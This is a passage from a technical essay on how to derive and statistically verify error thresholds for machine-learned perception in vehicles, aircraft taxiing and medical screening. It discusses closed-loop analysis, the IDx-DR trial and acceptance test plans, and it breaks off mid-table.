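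The anomaly detector reduced false positives enough to meet the third limit, but it increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The test data contain three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. In the published breakdown, the worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses over all distances, presumably because he looks unlike the figures in the training data. The complete system misses him in 3.8% of images and the woman in 0.13%, a difference that a limit of 7% on misses per image does not reveal. The limit also does not reflect that SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it, so one wrong rejection can make the system miss the worker for the whole encounter.

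Some of the counted errors, however, are harmless. Nearly all false positives involving the child occurred more than 80 metres away, where the child covers few pixels and the box's IoU was too low. Borg and colleagues point out that braking for a real child is the right reaction even if the box is badly drawn.

The complete system was also run in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. It braked at the first opportunity in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit. The detector made no mistake in either case, so no detection score could have predicted the collisions.

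### Weighting objects by danger

One remedy is to keep the counting but give each object a weight. Let mᵢ be 1 if the detector misses object i and 0 if it finds it, and let wᵢ be the probability that a miss leads to harm. The expected harm from misses is then

D = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ.

With weights of 0.4 for the child in the earlier example and 0.001 for each adult on the pavement, D is 0.4 for detector A and 0.001 for detector B. This reverses their ranking and makes B 400 times better. Such weights also connect the score to the acceptance criterion, since they correspond to the product of the three probabilities in ISO 21448's formula for hazardous behaviour.

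*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* proposes a model that weights objects by how critical they are. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, by Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, calculates a safety score for an individual vehicle that accounts for how long it takes to detect each object. In their virtual scenarios, a recall of 0.50 went with a safety score of 0.47, while a recall of 0.35 went with a score of 0.58, so detecting fewer objects could score as safer. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) cites several other safety-aware metrics, including one that ranks recall by collision risk.

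Volk and colleagues sort their score into five stages from "insufficient" to "excellent" and say that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. This caution seems right, because a stage called "good" cannot serve as an acceptance threshold unless someone can say how many failures to brake it corresponds to. The weights are also estimates of what other people will do, since an adult on the pavement may step into the road. A developer who chooses the weights after seeing the results can make a poor detector look good, so they should be fixed in advance, like the threshold.

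The simplest weights are one and zero. SMIRK's requirements use these by counting only objects that the car will reach within four seconds. This is cruder than a graded scale but much easier to check.

### When the output is a distance or an angle

A lane-keeping function estimates from each image how far the car is from the centre of its lane and which way it points. Every estimate has some error, so the developers have to work out from the car's motion how large an error it can tolerate and for how long.

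Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide drives in the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the function constantly reports the car 0.5 metres too far left, the controller steers right until the reported offset is zero, and the car settles 0.5 metres right of the centre. A constant position error reduces the margin by its own size. With a constant error in direction, the car keeps moving further from the centre. At 30 metres per second, a car that points one degree off drifts sideways at 0.52 metres per second and starts to leave its lane after about 1.5 seconds.

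A large error in a single image may have almost no effect on the car's path. If the controller reacts to the error with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the car moves half a centimetre in a tenth of a second, but 0.8 metres in 1.3 seconds. The limit should therefore specify both the size of an error and how long it persists. An average error over all images does not show how long large errors last.

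*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies a published system with such outputs, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and its angle to that line. Given the taxiway's dimensions, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. TaxiNet's average errors are 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. Both are well below the limits, but they are not enough to establish that the aircraft will stay on the taxiway, because that depends on how the controller responds to each error.

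### From the detector's errors to the vehicle's behaviour

A closed-loop analysis answers this by calculating with the detector and the controller together. The loop is closed because each command moves the vehicle and so changes what the camera sees next. The analysis starts from a confusion matrix, a table that gives for each true state x the share C(y, x) of images in which the network reports y. If the controller always reacts to a report in the same way, the probability that the vehicle moves from state s to state s′ is

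P(s → s′) = Σ C(y, x),

summed over all reports y that make the controller choose that move. These probabilities form a Markov chain, from which a program called a model checker computes how likely the vehicle is to violate a safety property.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies this to a car that approaches a pedestrian, some other object or an empty pavement. The car must stop just before the pedestrian and must not stop in the other two cases. The controller treats every classification from the network as correct. It brakes for a pedestrian, slows to a minimum speed for an object, and accelerates for an empty pavement. In 15 cases where a pedestrian is present, the network correctly reports a pedestrian in 10, an object in 2 and an empty pavement in 3.

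At the highest speed, the car has to slow down at every one of ten steps to stop in time. In the first nine, the report "object" helps as much as "pedestrian", but in the last only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of stopping is

(12/15)⁹ · (10/15) ≈ 0.09.

(Badithela and colleagues print 0.895, apparently with the decimal point misplaced.) A network that is right two-thirds of the time therefore stops this car about one time in eleven.

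The same calculation can run backwards, from a failure budget to a permitted error rate. With Pai's budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, and a chance p of a harmful error at each of the ten steps, the condition is (1 − p)¹⁰ ≥ 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁴, so p may be at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. Pai's warning system can meet the same budget with a miss rate of 12.4% per image, about 6,000 times higher, because it needs detections in only half of its images. Clustered errors make Pai's confirmation rule ineffective, but they help a car that fails after any single error, since ten errors in one approach do no more damage than one.

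Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when nothing was there, so maximising either score could not satisfy all the requirements. A developer can use the computed probabilities to choose a cut-off at which the car meets both limits, if one exists.

For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the outputs into five positions and three headings and compared them with the truth on 11,108 images. The network reported the correct position class in 62% of images and the correct heading class in 70%. This is the matrix for the heading:

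| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The published matrices and controller rules are enough to trace the shortest route to a violation by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The controller turns it right with a probability of 27%, mostly because the network has reported that the aircraft points left. The aircraft is now right of the line and points right. If the network next reports that it is on the line and points left, the controller turns it right again, past the limit of 35 degrees. The probability of this second mistake is 3.7%, so the aircraft exceeds the limit within two decisions with a probability of 0.27 · 0.037, or about 1%.

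The route also shows which errors need the strictest limits. Halving the 10.7% in the last row would nearly halve the probability of this violation, while halving the 2.1% in the first row would not change it. If every error in both matrices became ten times rarer, the probability would fall to about 1 in 90,000, because the route usually requires one error at the first decision and two at the second.

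Păsăreanu and colleagues added a runtime monitor that checks the network's internal values and takes another image when they look suspicious. The monitor accepted 82% of the images, and the network was more accurate on those. With the monitor, the probability of the two-step violation fell to about 0.4%.

These figures depend on the error model. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change. Their chain also treats the error at each step as independent of the one before. If whatever made the network report "left" in the first image does so again in the second, the probability of the violation rises from 1% to about 9%. The grid of states is also coarse. Two turns take the aircraft from straight ahead to beyond 35 degrees, so the 1% may reflect the model more than Boeing's aircraft. Finally, the matrix contains zeros, which do not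 prove that an error never happens. For example, the network did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, but it might do so for other images.

The researchers tried to account for the limited data by computing confidence intervals. This calculation left out transitions they had never observed, and the program could not get beyond four steps in two hours. Without the intervals, calculating 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

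*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) improves the error model by building a separate one for each environmental condition. Suppose two errors in a row cause a violation, and the network errs in 1% of images in clear light and 30% in low sun, which affects a tenth of all journeys. The average error rate of 3.9% would give a violation probability of 0.15%. Calculating the probability for each condition and then averaging gives 0.91%, six times as high. The chain still treats errors within each condition as independent, so a scratch on the lens that causes the same error throughout a journey would need its own condition.

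## Taking the threshold from human or existing performance

Deriving a limit from a risk budget takes a long chain of estimates. If people or other devices already do the same job, a developer can skip these estimates and require the function to perform at least as well. Positive risk balance applies this idea to a whole vehicle. For a single learned function, diagnostic software is the best case to study, because doctors have long done the same task and researchers have measured how well they do it.

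### Goals, margins and confidence bounds

The simplest version uses a fixed performance goal p₀, such as finding 80% of patients who have a disease. The developer tests the function on a sample of patients and calculates a lower confidence bound L, a value that the true performance exceeds with a stated confidence. The function passes if

L > p₀.

The measured result therefore has to exceed the goal by a margin, which must be larger in a small trial than in a large one.

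A developer can also compare the function directly with a doctor or an accepted device. A superiority test requires the lower bound of the difference p(new) − p(old) to be above zero. A non-inferiority test requires it only to be above −δ, where δ is a margin fixed in advance. The invented results below use a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Measured difference | Confidence interval | Superior? | Non-inferior? |
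|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +1 to +7 | yes | yes |
| −1 point | −4 to +2 | no | yes |
| −1 point | −9 to +7 | no | no |
| −3 points | −4.5 to −1.5 | no | yes |

The third device performed as well as the second, but its trial was too small to prove it. The fourth is clearly worse than the old device and still passes. A margin of 5 points permits up to 50 more missed cases per 1,000 patients with the disease, so someone has to decide what benefit to patients would justify this, perhaps a cheaper test or one closer to home. Choosing the margin therefore means deciding how much added risk to accept, even when the threshold comes from an existing device.

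Margins can also add up. If each version of a product only has to come within 2 points of the one before, five updates can lower performance by 10 points. Comparing every version with the original, or with a fixed goal, prevents this.

### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. It reports whether a patient has more than the mild form and should see an eye specialist, without a doctor having to check the images first. In 2017, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it at ten primary care clinics in the United States on 900 adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). The maker, IDx, funded the trial.

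Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. The trial used those grades as the correct answers. It measured sensitivity (also called recall), the share of diseased patients the system finds, and specificity, the share of the other patients it clears.

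| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Value assumed in planning the trial | 85% | 82.5% |
| Observed | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Estimate from the planned statistical model | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. For specificity, even the lower bound exceeds the goal. For sensitivity, the estimate exceeds 85% but the lower bound is 81.8%. At its stated confidence, the trial established only that sensitivity is above 75%. By a simple binomial calculation, the system would have had to find about 179 of the 198 diseased patients, instead of 173, to establish 85%. By the same calculation, a system with a true sensitivity of only 80% would have passed the trial about one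 time in three.

Abràmoff and colleagues say only that the goals reflect the expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. They don't relate the goals to how many people would lose their sight. They cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found on average 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading scale. The 75% limit is just above the highest of these figures, but they don't give that as the reason for choosing it.

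Whether a system meets such a goal also depends on the expert grading it is compared with. An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, where the experts graded the same flat images that the software received and so could not see swelling that shows up only in stereo. In the clinics, the experts had better images covering more than twice the area. The laboratory figure would have met any of the goals above, but a clinic could have learned little from it about how many patients the system would miss.

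The system gave no result for another 33 patients because their images were too poor. Ten of these patients had the disease, and counting them as misses would lower sensitivity to 83%. Excluding patients without a result is defensible as long as clinics retest or refer them, as instructed in the product's warnings, but a trial plan should specify how to count them before anyone sees the results.

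### How the FDA treats such goals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. It gave its reasons in FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, a decision summary that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces on its page *IDx-DR*. The main risk is that the device will miss a patient who has retinopathy. The FDA considered this risk limited because retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings may still find it, and because patients are supposed to see an eye specialist every year.

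This explains how a system that misses 13% of patients with the disease can be acceptable when Pai's warning system may miss only one no-entry sign in 5,000, a limit more than 600 times stricter. A patient the system misses can be tested again a year later, which is no help when an aircraft misses a sign. The benefits also depend on how many people the test reaches. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined on schedule. If 1,000 people have the disease and half of them see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, 365 get a diagnosis. If a test at the family doctor's reaches 80% of them and finds 87% of cases, 696 do. Most of this gain comes from reaching more people, which a comparison of sensitivities doesn't measure.

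Yearly screening catches missed disease mainly because the disease becomes easier to see between tests. A second test in the same week would probably miss it again. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them every usable set of images led to the same result.

The FDA also set conditions for later products of the same type. Manufacturers must test sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use and give a confidence interval for each. They may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification. Applying this rule would have exposed the problem with Pai's twelve images of one sign. The conditions set no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

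The goals therefore differ between products. For a competing system, AEYE Health's *Pivotal Prospective Clinical Trial to Demonstrate the Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS* (2021) required lower confidence bounds of at least 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, both well above the values that IDx-DR had to rule out. According to Innolitics, the system achieved 93.0% and 91.4%, which corresponds to 53 of 57 diseased patients and 370 of 405 others. With so few diseased patients, one more miss would have put the sensitivity bound below its goal. Innolitics also reports that specificity fell slightly short of its goal in a further analysis that used two images per eye instead of one. The FDA still cleared the product in November 2022. AEYE Health argued in its submission that the shortfall posed no risk because sensitivity was high, which is reasonable for safety, since a false alarm leads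 to an unnecessary visit to a specialist.

The maker of IDx-DR compared an updated version, cleared in June 2022, with the earlier one instead of setting a separate numerical goal for it. Innolitics gives sensitivities of 87.69% for the new version and 87.37% for the old. The comparison used data from the original trial, which makes it inexpensive and direct, but a developer who tests successive versions on the same patients will eventually fit the product to those patients.

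Manufacturers still discuss goals with the FDA before a trial. The agency advised on the endpoints and statistical tests for a 2023 trial of IDx-DR's successor, which works with a cheaper handheld camera, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the manufacturer, report three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients. These trials also used a reading centre as the reference.

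### If a person can still see it

Doctors' sensitivity is a single figure, but engineers may also want to know how well a network should cope with frost, blur or poor light. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no generally accepted definition of this kind of robustness. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose a definition that a program can check. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

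They first need a scale for the size of a change, because the same setting of a brightness filter can ruin one picture and improve another. They use

Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure that tracks people's judgements of image quality closely. Δ is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image, and it approaches 1 as the image becomes useless.

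Hu and colleagues then recruited about 2,000 people online to look at pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, for 200 milliseconds each and decide whether they showed a car. For each of eight kinds of change, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge every image, which gave 80,000 answers. No one saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the answers by Δ and looked for the point at which accuracy became significantly worse. They did the same for consistency, meaning how often people gave the same answer for the altered image as for the original.

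| Change to the image | Accuracy falls above Δ = | Consistency falls above Δ = |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The network has to keep its own performance up to these limits. For accuracy, the requirement is

accuracy(altered images with Δ ≤ t) ≥ accuracy(original images),

where t is the limit in the table. The consistency requirement needs no labels, so developers can check it on images that nobody has annotated.

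The limits hardly changed when Hu and colleagues recalculated them from random subsets of 60% of the images, but they do not carry over to other kinds of images. For CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A car maker would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras, but this would be fairly quick. For one kind of change, the 5,000 glances at altered images add up to less than 17 minutes.

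Hu and colleagues applied the method to 13 networks and report that it revealed weaknesses that existing methods had missed. In their worked example, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, fell by 0.45 percentage points with added noise, with a standard error of 0.61. The upper 95% bound on the loss is 0.45 + 1.645 · 0.61, or about 1.45 points. The network fails because the bound has to be zero or less.

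This is a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero, and it seems too strict. A network that is exactly as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones would fail it 95% of the time, however many images the developers used. With a margin of 2 points, ResNet50 would pass. A developer who adopts the method should therefore choose a margin and justify it by the harm the extra errors could do.

The requirement is lenient in another respect, because it compares the network's accuracy on altered images with its own accuracy on clean ones. A network that does poorly on clean images can therefore pass by doing no worse on altered ones. In a small example by Hu and colleagues, a network with 33% accuracy on both clean and altered images meets the accuracy requirement. The method therefore has to be used with a separate limit on errors in clean images.

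### What equal performance leaves out

A person and a network with equal scores can make different mistakes. If each misses 2 pedestrians in 100, the person may miss two distant figures in the dark, while the network may miss one of those and a woman crossing in full daylight. An attentive driver would have seen her, and she has no reason to expect that the car won't.

A developer can respond by setting a separate goal for the cases that everybody gets right. The IDx-DR results are encouraging, since only one of the 25 patients the system missed had sight-threatening disease according to the photographs, and the system found all 16 patients with the most advanced form. But 16 out of 16 is weak evidence, because the true sensitivity could still be as low as 83% at 95% confidence. A different kind of scan also identified 19 patients with swelling at the centre of the retina, and the system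 missed three of them. Easy or severe cases need their own goal and enough patients to test it.

Measured human performance also depends on which people the developer picks and how they are tested. A system with a sensitivity of 50% would be better than the ophthalmologists in two of the studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite and much worse than those in the third. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, people given more than a fifth of a second to view each image would probably have recognised cars in worse images, and the network would then have had to meet a stricter requirement. A fixed goal measured against an expert reference is less arbitrary, because a developer can't make the product look better by comparing it with weaker doctors. Someone still has to choose the goal, and may publish little justification for it, as in the IDx-DR trial.

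The most serious difficulty is that people and networks use images differently. A driver who is unsure about a shape in the fog slows down and looks again. A network that matches the driver's accuracy on single images may still report an empty road with full confidence, all the way up to the object.

Different people also make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a program makes the same ones. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR. A patient whose doctor overlooks the disease may see a more careful doctor next time, but another clinic with the same software will probably repeat the miss. In traffic, a whole fleet could fail to recognise the same unusual vehicle on the same day.

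Testing the product as people will use it answers part of this objection. In the IDx-DR trial, ordinary clinic staff took the pictures, and sensitivity was ten percentage points lower than in the laboratory. The equivalent for a car would be to compare complete encounters, including the decision to slow down, with those of competent drivers. The threshold is then again a limit per encounter, and human performance on single images serves best as a minimum that a network has to reach before the developers pay for the larger test.

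## How much test data shows that a threshold is met

A limit on a miss rate applies to the rate in service, which nobody can observe before the product goes on sale. Tests give only a measured rate, so the developer also needs an acceptance rule that sets how many tests to run and how many misses to allow. The obvious rule, accepting the detector whenever its measured rate is below the limit, can pass a detector whose true rate is above it. With a limit of 10%, this rule allows up to two misses in 29 tests (6.9%), and a detector with a true miss rate of 12% would pass nearly one time in three.

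A safer rule, like the confidence bounds in the IDx-DR trial, keeps the chance of accepting a function that isn't good enough at or below δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) also separate two ways of not passing. The function misses the target if the whole confidence interval for its error rate lies above the limit, and the result is inconclusive if the interval includes the limit.

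### Tests without a failure

A function that fails each independent test with probability p gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to be no more than δ at the limit p, the number of tests has to be

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

This zero-failure bound gives n = 28.4 for a limit of 10% and 95% confidence, so 29 tests without a miss are enough. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln(0.05) is about 3, so n is about 3/p. By the same "rule of three", n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The figure of 9 million test kilometres without unintended braking came from the same calculation.

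The argument also works for a function that outputs a distance or an angle. The largest of 59 independent errors exceeds the 95th percentile of all errors with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or 95.2%. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) applies this limit, which originated with Wilks, to a simulated device. A developer who prefers to use the second-largest error, so that one outlier doesn't decide the result, needs 93 tests.

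### What a small test costs the developer

The 29-test plan protects the public well, but a developer can easily fail it with a detector that meets the limit. A detector with a true miss rate of 5%, half the limit, has about a 23% chance of passing (0.95²⁹). To have an 80% chance, a detector needs a true miss rate of no more than 0.77%, about one-thirteenth of the limit.

Allowing some failures helps, provided that the test gets longer. If the plan allows c failures in n tests, the chance of passing is

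P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to c.

For each c, the developer finds the smallest n that keeps this chance at or below 5% for a detector exactly at the 10% limit.

| Misses allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 5% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |
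| 5 | 103 | 59% | over 99% |
| 10 | 167 | 78% | over 99% |

All five plans protect the public equally against a detector at the limit. A team that believes its detector misses 1% can choose a short test, while one that believes its detector misses 5% should run the long test or improve the detector first.

The team has to choose the plan before testing. If it can start with 29 tests and add 17 more after one miss to reach the 46-test plan, a detector at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.2%.

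### Images or encounters

Pai's warning system has two limits that a developer could test, a miss rate of 10% per image and 2 missed signs in 10,000 encounters. Showing that the system meets the image limit takes 29 images without a miss, which three approaches to a sign would supply. Showing that it meets the encounter limit takes 14,978 encounters without a miss, or about 7,500 flights at two signs per flight.

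The image test is about 500 times smaller because it relies mostly on the binomial model, which falsely assumes that misses in successive images are independent. A network that meets the image limit could still miss 0.22% of signs if image misses have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example.

The large test would quickly expose such a network, which has a probability of about 89% of missing at least one sign in the first 1,000 encounters. A developer can therefore start the direct test without committing to run all of it, because a bad system will probably fail early and only a good one will need the full number of encounters. The plan can also permit one miss, provided it does so from the start, but the test then needs about 23,700 encounters.

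### Hoeffding's inequality and tighter bounds

Pai takes another route to a sample size. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a measured average of n independent values between 0 and 1 lies more than ε away from the true average:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai's sample size of 26,393 independent images follows from δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, which is half the gap between his limits for testing and for service.

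Pai himself calls this number pessimistic. The inequality holds for any distribution, so it has to cover the worst case, in which half of the outputs are wrong and the measured rate fluctuates most. At a miss rate of 10% the variance is 0.09 instead of 0.25. The inequality also guards against errors in both directions, although overestimating the miss rate is harmless. Pai suggests the normal approximation as one alternative. It gives

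n ≈ z² · p · (1 − p) / ε²,

where z is 3.29 for δ = 0.001, and the number of images falls to about 6,800.

Hoeffding's inequality is impractical for rare failures because its sample size grows with 1/ε², whereas that of the zero-failure bound grows with 1/p. Even in its one-sided form, the inequality would require 37 million encounters without a miss to show the budget of 2 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, while the zero-failure bound requires 14,978. The difference is already visible in small samples. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a paper on simulated neural circuits, notes that with 32 tests the inequality adds 0.216 to the measured average, while the exact binomial calculation limits the failure rate to about 0.09 if none of the 32 failed.

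The normal approximation has the opposite fault. If a detector misses nothing in 29 tests, the approximation estimates its miss rate as zero, with no margin of error. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies learned by trial and error, therefore rejects such approximations as unsafe for rates near 0 and 1. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the exact binomial method used for the plans in the table. After k failures in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is δ.

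The exact binomial method requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. If the developer scores each recording by the share of objects missed, a more general bound is necessary. Patel and Jung use a refinement of Hoeffding's inequality that accepts such fractions. When a test has no errors, the refinement needs no more data than the zero-failure bound, which makes it a better default than the plain inequality.

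### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers designed to contain the true one with a chosen probability. *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) uses it to derive lower bounds on a network's reliability. Other researchers have used one variant, training-conditional conformal prediction, to certify that a controlled system is safe.

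Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that training-conditional conformal prediction does not provide valid safety guarantees. When each trial ends either safely or unsafely, the method predicts either "safe" or "safe or unsafe" for the next one, and the second prediction is always correct but uninformative. The method guarantees how often its predictions are good enough over many repetitions, and this guarantee can hold because the uninformative prediction comes up often enough. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the failure rate of the particular system being tested. Coppola and Mazo recommend binomial intervals instead.

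The advice is sound, though conformal prediction is less wrong than it sounds. It predicts "safe" only if the data contain no more failures than its settings allow. If the developer fixes those settings beforehand and counts a prediction of "safe or unsafe" as a failed test, the result is an ordinary acceptance plan. With 29 trials, a limit of 10% and no failures allowed, it is exactly the 29-test plan. Conformal prediction therefore saves no data here, and it makes the result easier to misread.

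### Frames from one recording

Every formula so far counts independent tests. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contain 300 images, but they show the same street in the same light. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If the data consist of recordings with m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same recording, then n frames are worth

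n(eff) = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With 100 recordings of 300 frames and ρ = 0.2, the 30,000 frames are worth 493. Making each recording twice as long raises this to only 497, because the effective number can never exceed the number of recordings divided by ρ. The developer needs more recordings, and a few frames from each would do almost as well.

The developer can estimate the denominator from the test itself by comparing the variation in miss rate between recordings with the variation expected by chance. At an average miss rate of 10%, the miss rates of recordings with 300 independent frames each would have a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 13.5 points, the variance is about 61 times what chance would produce, and the developer should divide the number of frames by 61.

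Peleska and colleagues take their confidence limit for the railway obstacle detector from the variation between groups of images directly:

upper limit = p̄ + t · s / √w.

Here w is the number of groups, p̄ their average rate of missed obstacles, s the standard deviation of that rate between groups, and t a factor from Student's distribution that depends on w and δ. Each group contains randomly selected images. If the images come from a limited number of recordings, random selection spreads each recording over all the groups and hides the clustering. The same formula would account for the clustering if each group contained images from only one recording.

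Neither correction works when the test produces no failures, because there is no variation to measure. The cautious choice is to count each recording as one test. A hundred recordings without a miss show that fewer than 3% of such recordings contain a miss. Patel and Jung count this way unless someone has shown that the frames are independent. Two well-known public data sets are too small to show an error rate of 1% when counted this way.

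Whole encounters can also be dependent. If an aircraft taxis past the same 20 signs until it has 14,978 encounters, the test covers only 20 signs. Other airports have signs that are more faded, stand in front of a busier background or face the evening sun, and the test cannot show how many of those signs the system would miss.

### Test data that the team has used before

A test at 95% confidence accepts a detector whose true performance is exactly at the limit one time in 20. If a team tests ten such versions, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing the same test data for all ten can be worse, because the team can train each version on images like those the previous one got wrong.

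Test data can overlap with training data by accident. When developers divide video frames at random between the two sets, nearly identical neighbouring frames end up in both, so the detector is tested on images much like those it was trained on. Assigning each recording entirely to one set avoids this.

A team that needs several attempts can keep the same overall confidence by dividing δ by the number of attempts. With ten attempts at the budget of 2 in 10,000, each has to reach 99.5% confidence, which takes 26,489 encounters without a miss instead of 14,978. That is less than twice as many per attempt, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. *Targeted search* gives a similar example with 120 models. If none of 1,000 randomly varied devices exceeds an error limit, the rate of devices that exceed it is below 0.37% for a single model at 97.5% confidence, and below 0.78%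 for all 120 models at once at 95% confidence.

The division still works when the team changes its detector after a failed attempt, as long as the team learns only that the attempt failed. There is then only one possible second version and one possible third, so ten attempts count as ten tests. If the team sees its score or the failed images, the next version can depend on the details of the test data, and dividing by ten is no longer enough. An outside body should therefore keep the test data, report only "pass" or "fail", and replace the data when the agreed attempts run out.

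### Wrong labels

Errors in the labels matter little when the limit is 10% and a great deal when it is 2 in 10,000. Let u be the share of the detector's misses that wrong labels hide, and v the share of its correct outputs that wrong labels turn into apparent misses. The measured miss rate is then

measured = p · (1 − u) + (1 − p) · v.

With v = 0.001, a perfect detector has a measured miss rate of 0.1%, which is five times the budget. The developers will notice this and can easily correct it by having people re-examine every apparent miss.

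Hidden misses are more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to look for them. Both the detector and the person labelling the video may miss a faded sign at dusk, and the encounter then never enters the test. If labellers miss half of the signs that the detector misses (u = 0.5), the true miss rate is twice the measured one, and a failure-free test has to cover 29,956 encounters rather than 14,978. Re-examining the apparent misses doesn't help, since it can only lower the measured rate.

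Developers can remedy this by using labels that do not depend on the same images. For example, they can use an airport's plan of its signs, or fit a test car with a better sensor than the product will have. If the test is too large to check fully this way, they can check a random sample and estimate u from the misses that the labellers overlooked.

### Enriched test data

Developers often include more night scenes or more children in their test data than they would meet by chance, so that the test covers rare cases. The overall miss rate in such data differs from the rate in service. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every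 four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%.

Both testers can get the right answer by weighting their results. If group g makes up a share π(g) of the cases in service, and the test contains n(g) of them with k(g) errors, the estimate is

p = Σ π(g) · k(g) / n(g).

For the tester with 900 dogs, the weighted estimate of the error rate is 3/7 · 15% + 4/7 · 5% = 9.3%. Although it uses 1,000 images, this estimate is only about as precise as one from 465 images drawn at random, because the 100 cat images carry more than half of the weight.

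Enrichment weakens the result even more when the test finds no errors. In the worst case, all the remaining errors are on cats. If the function makes no errors on 100 cat images, its error rate on cats could still be as high as 3%, or 1.7% overall. With 1,000 random images and no errors, the overall limit would be 0.3%. The enriched test therefore provides only as much evidence as about 175 random images, which is the smallest value of n(g)/π(g) for any group. Developers who enrich their data should calculate this value before they start collecting, and make sure they include enough of the common cases. They also need to know the shares π(g), and any error in these directly affects the result.

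### Choosing the confidence level

Higher confidence is fairly cheap. For the budget of 2 missed signs in 10,000, the number of encounters without a miss grows as follows.

| Confidence | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
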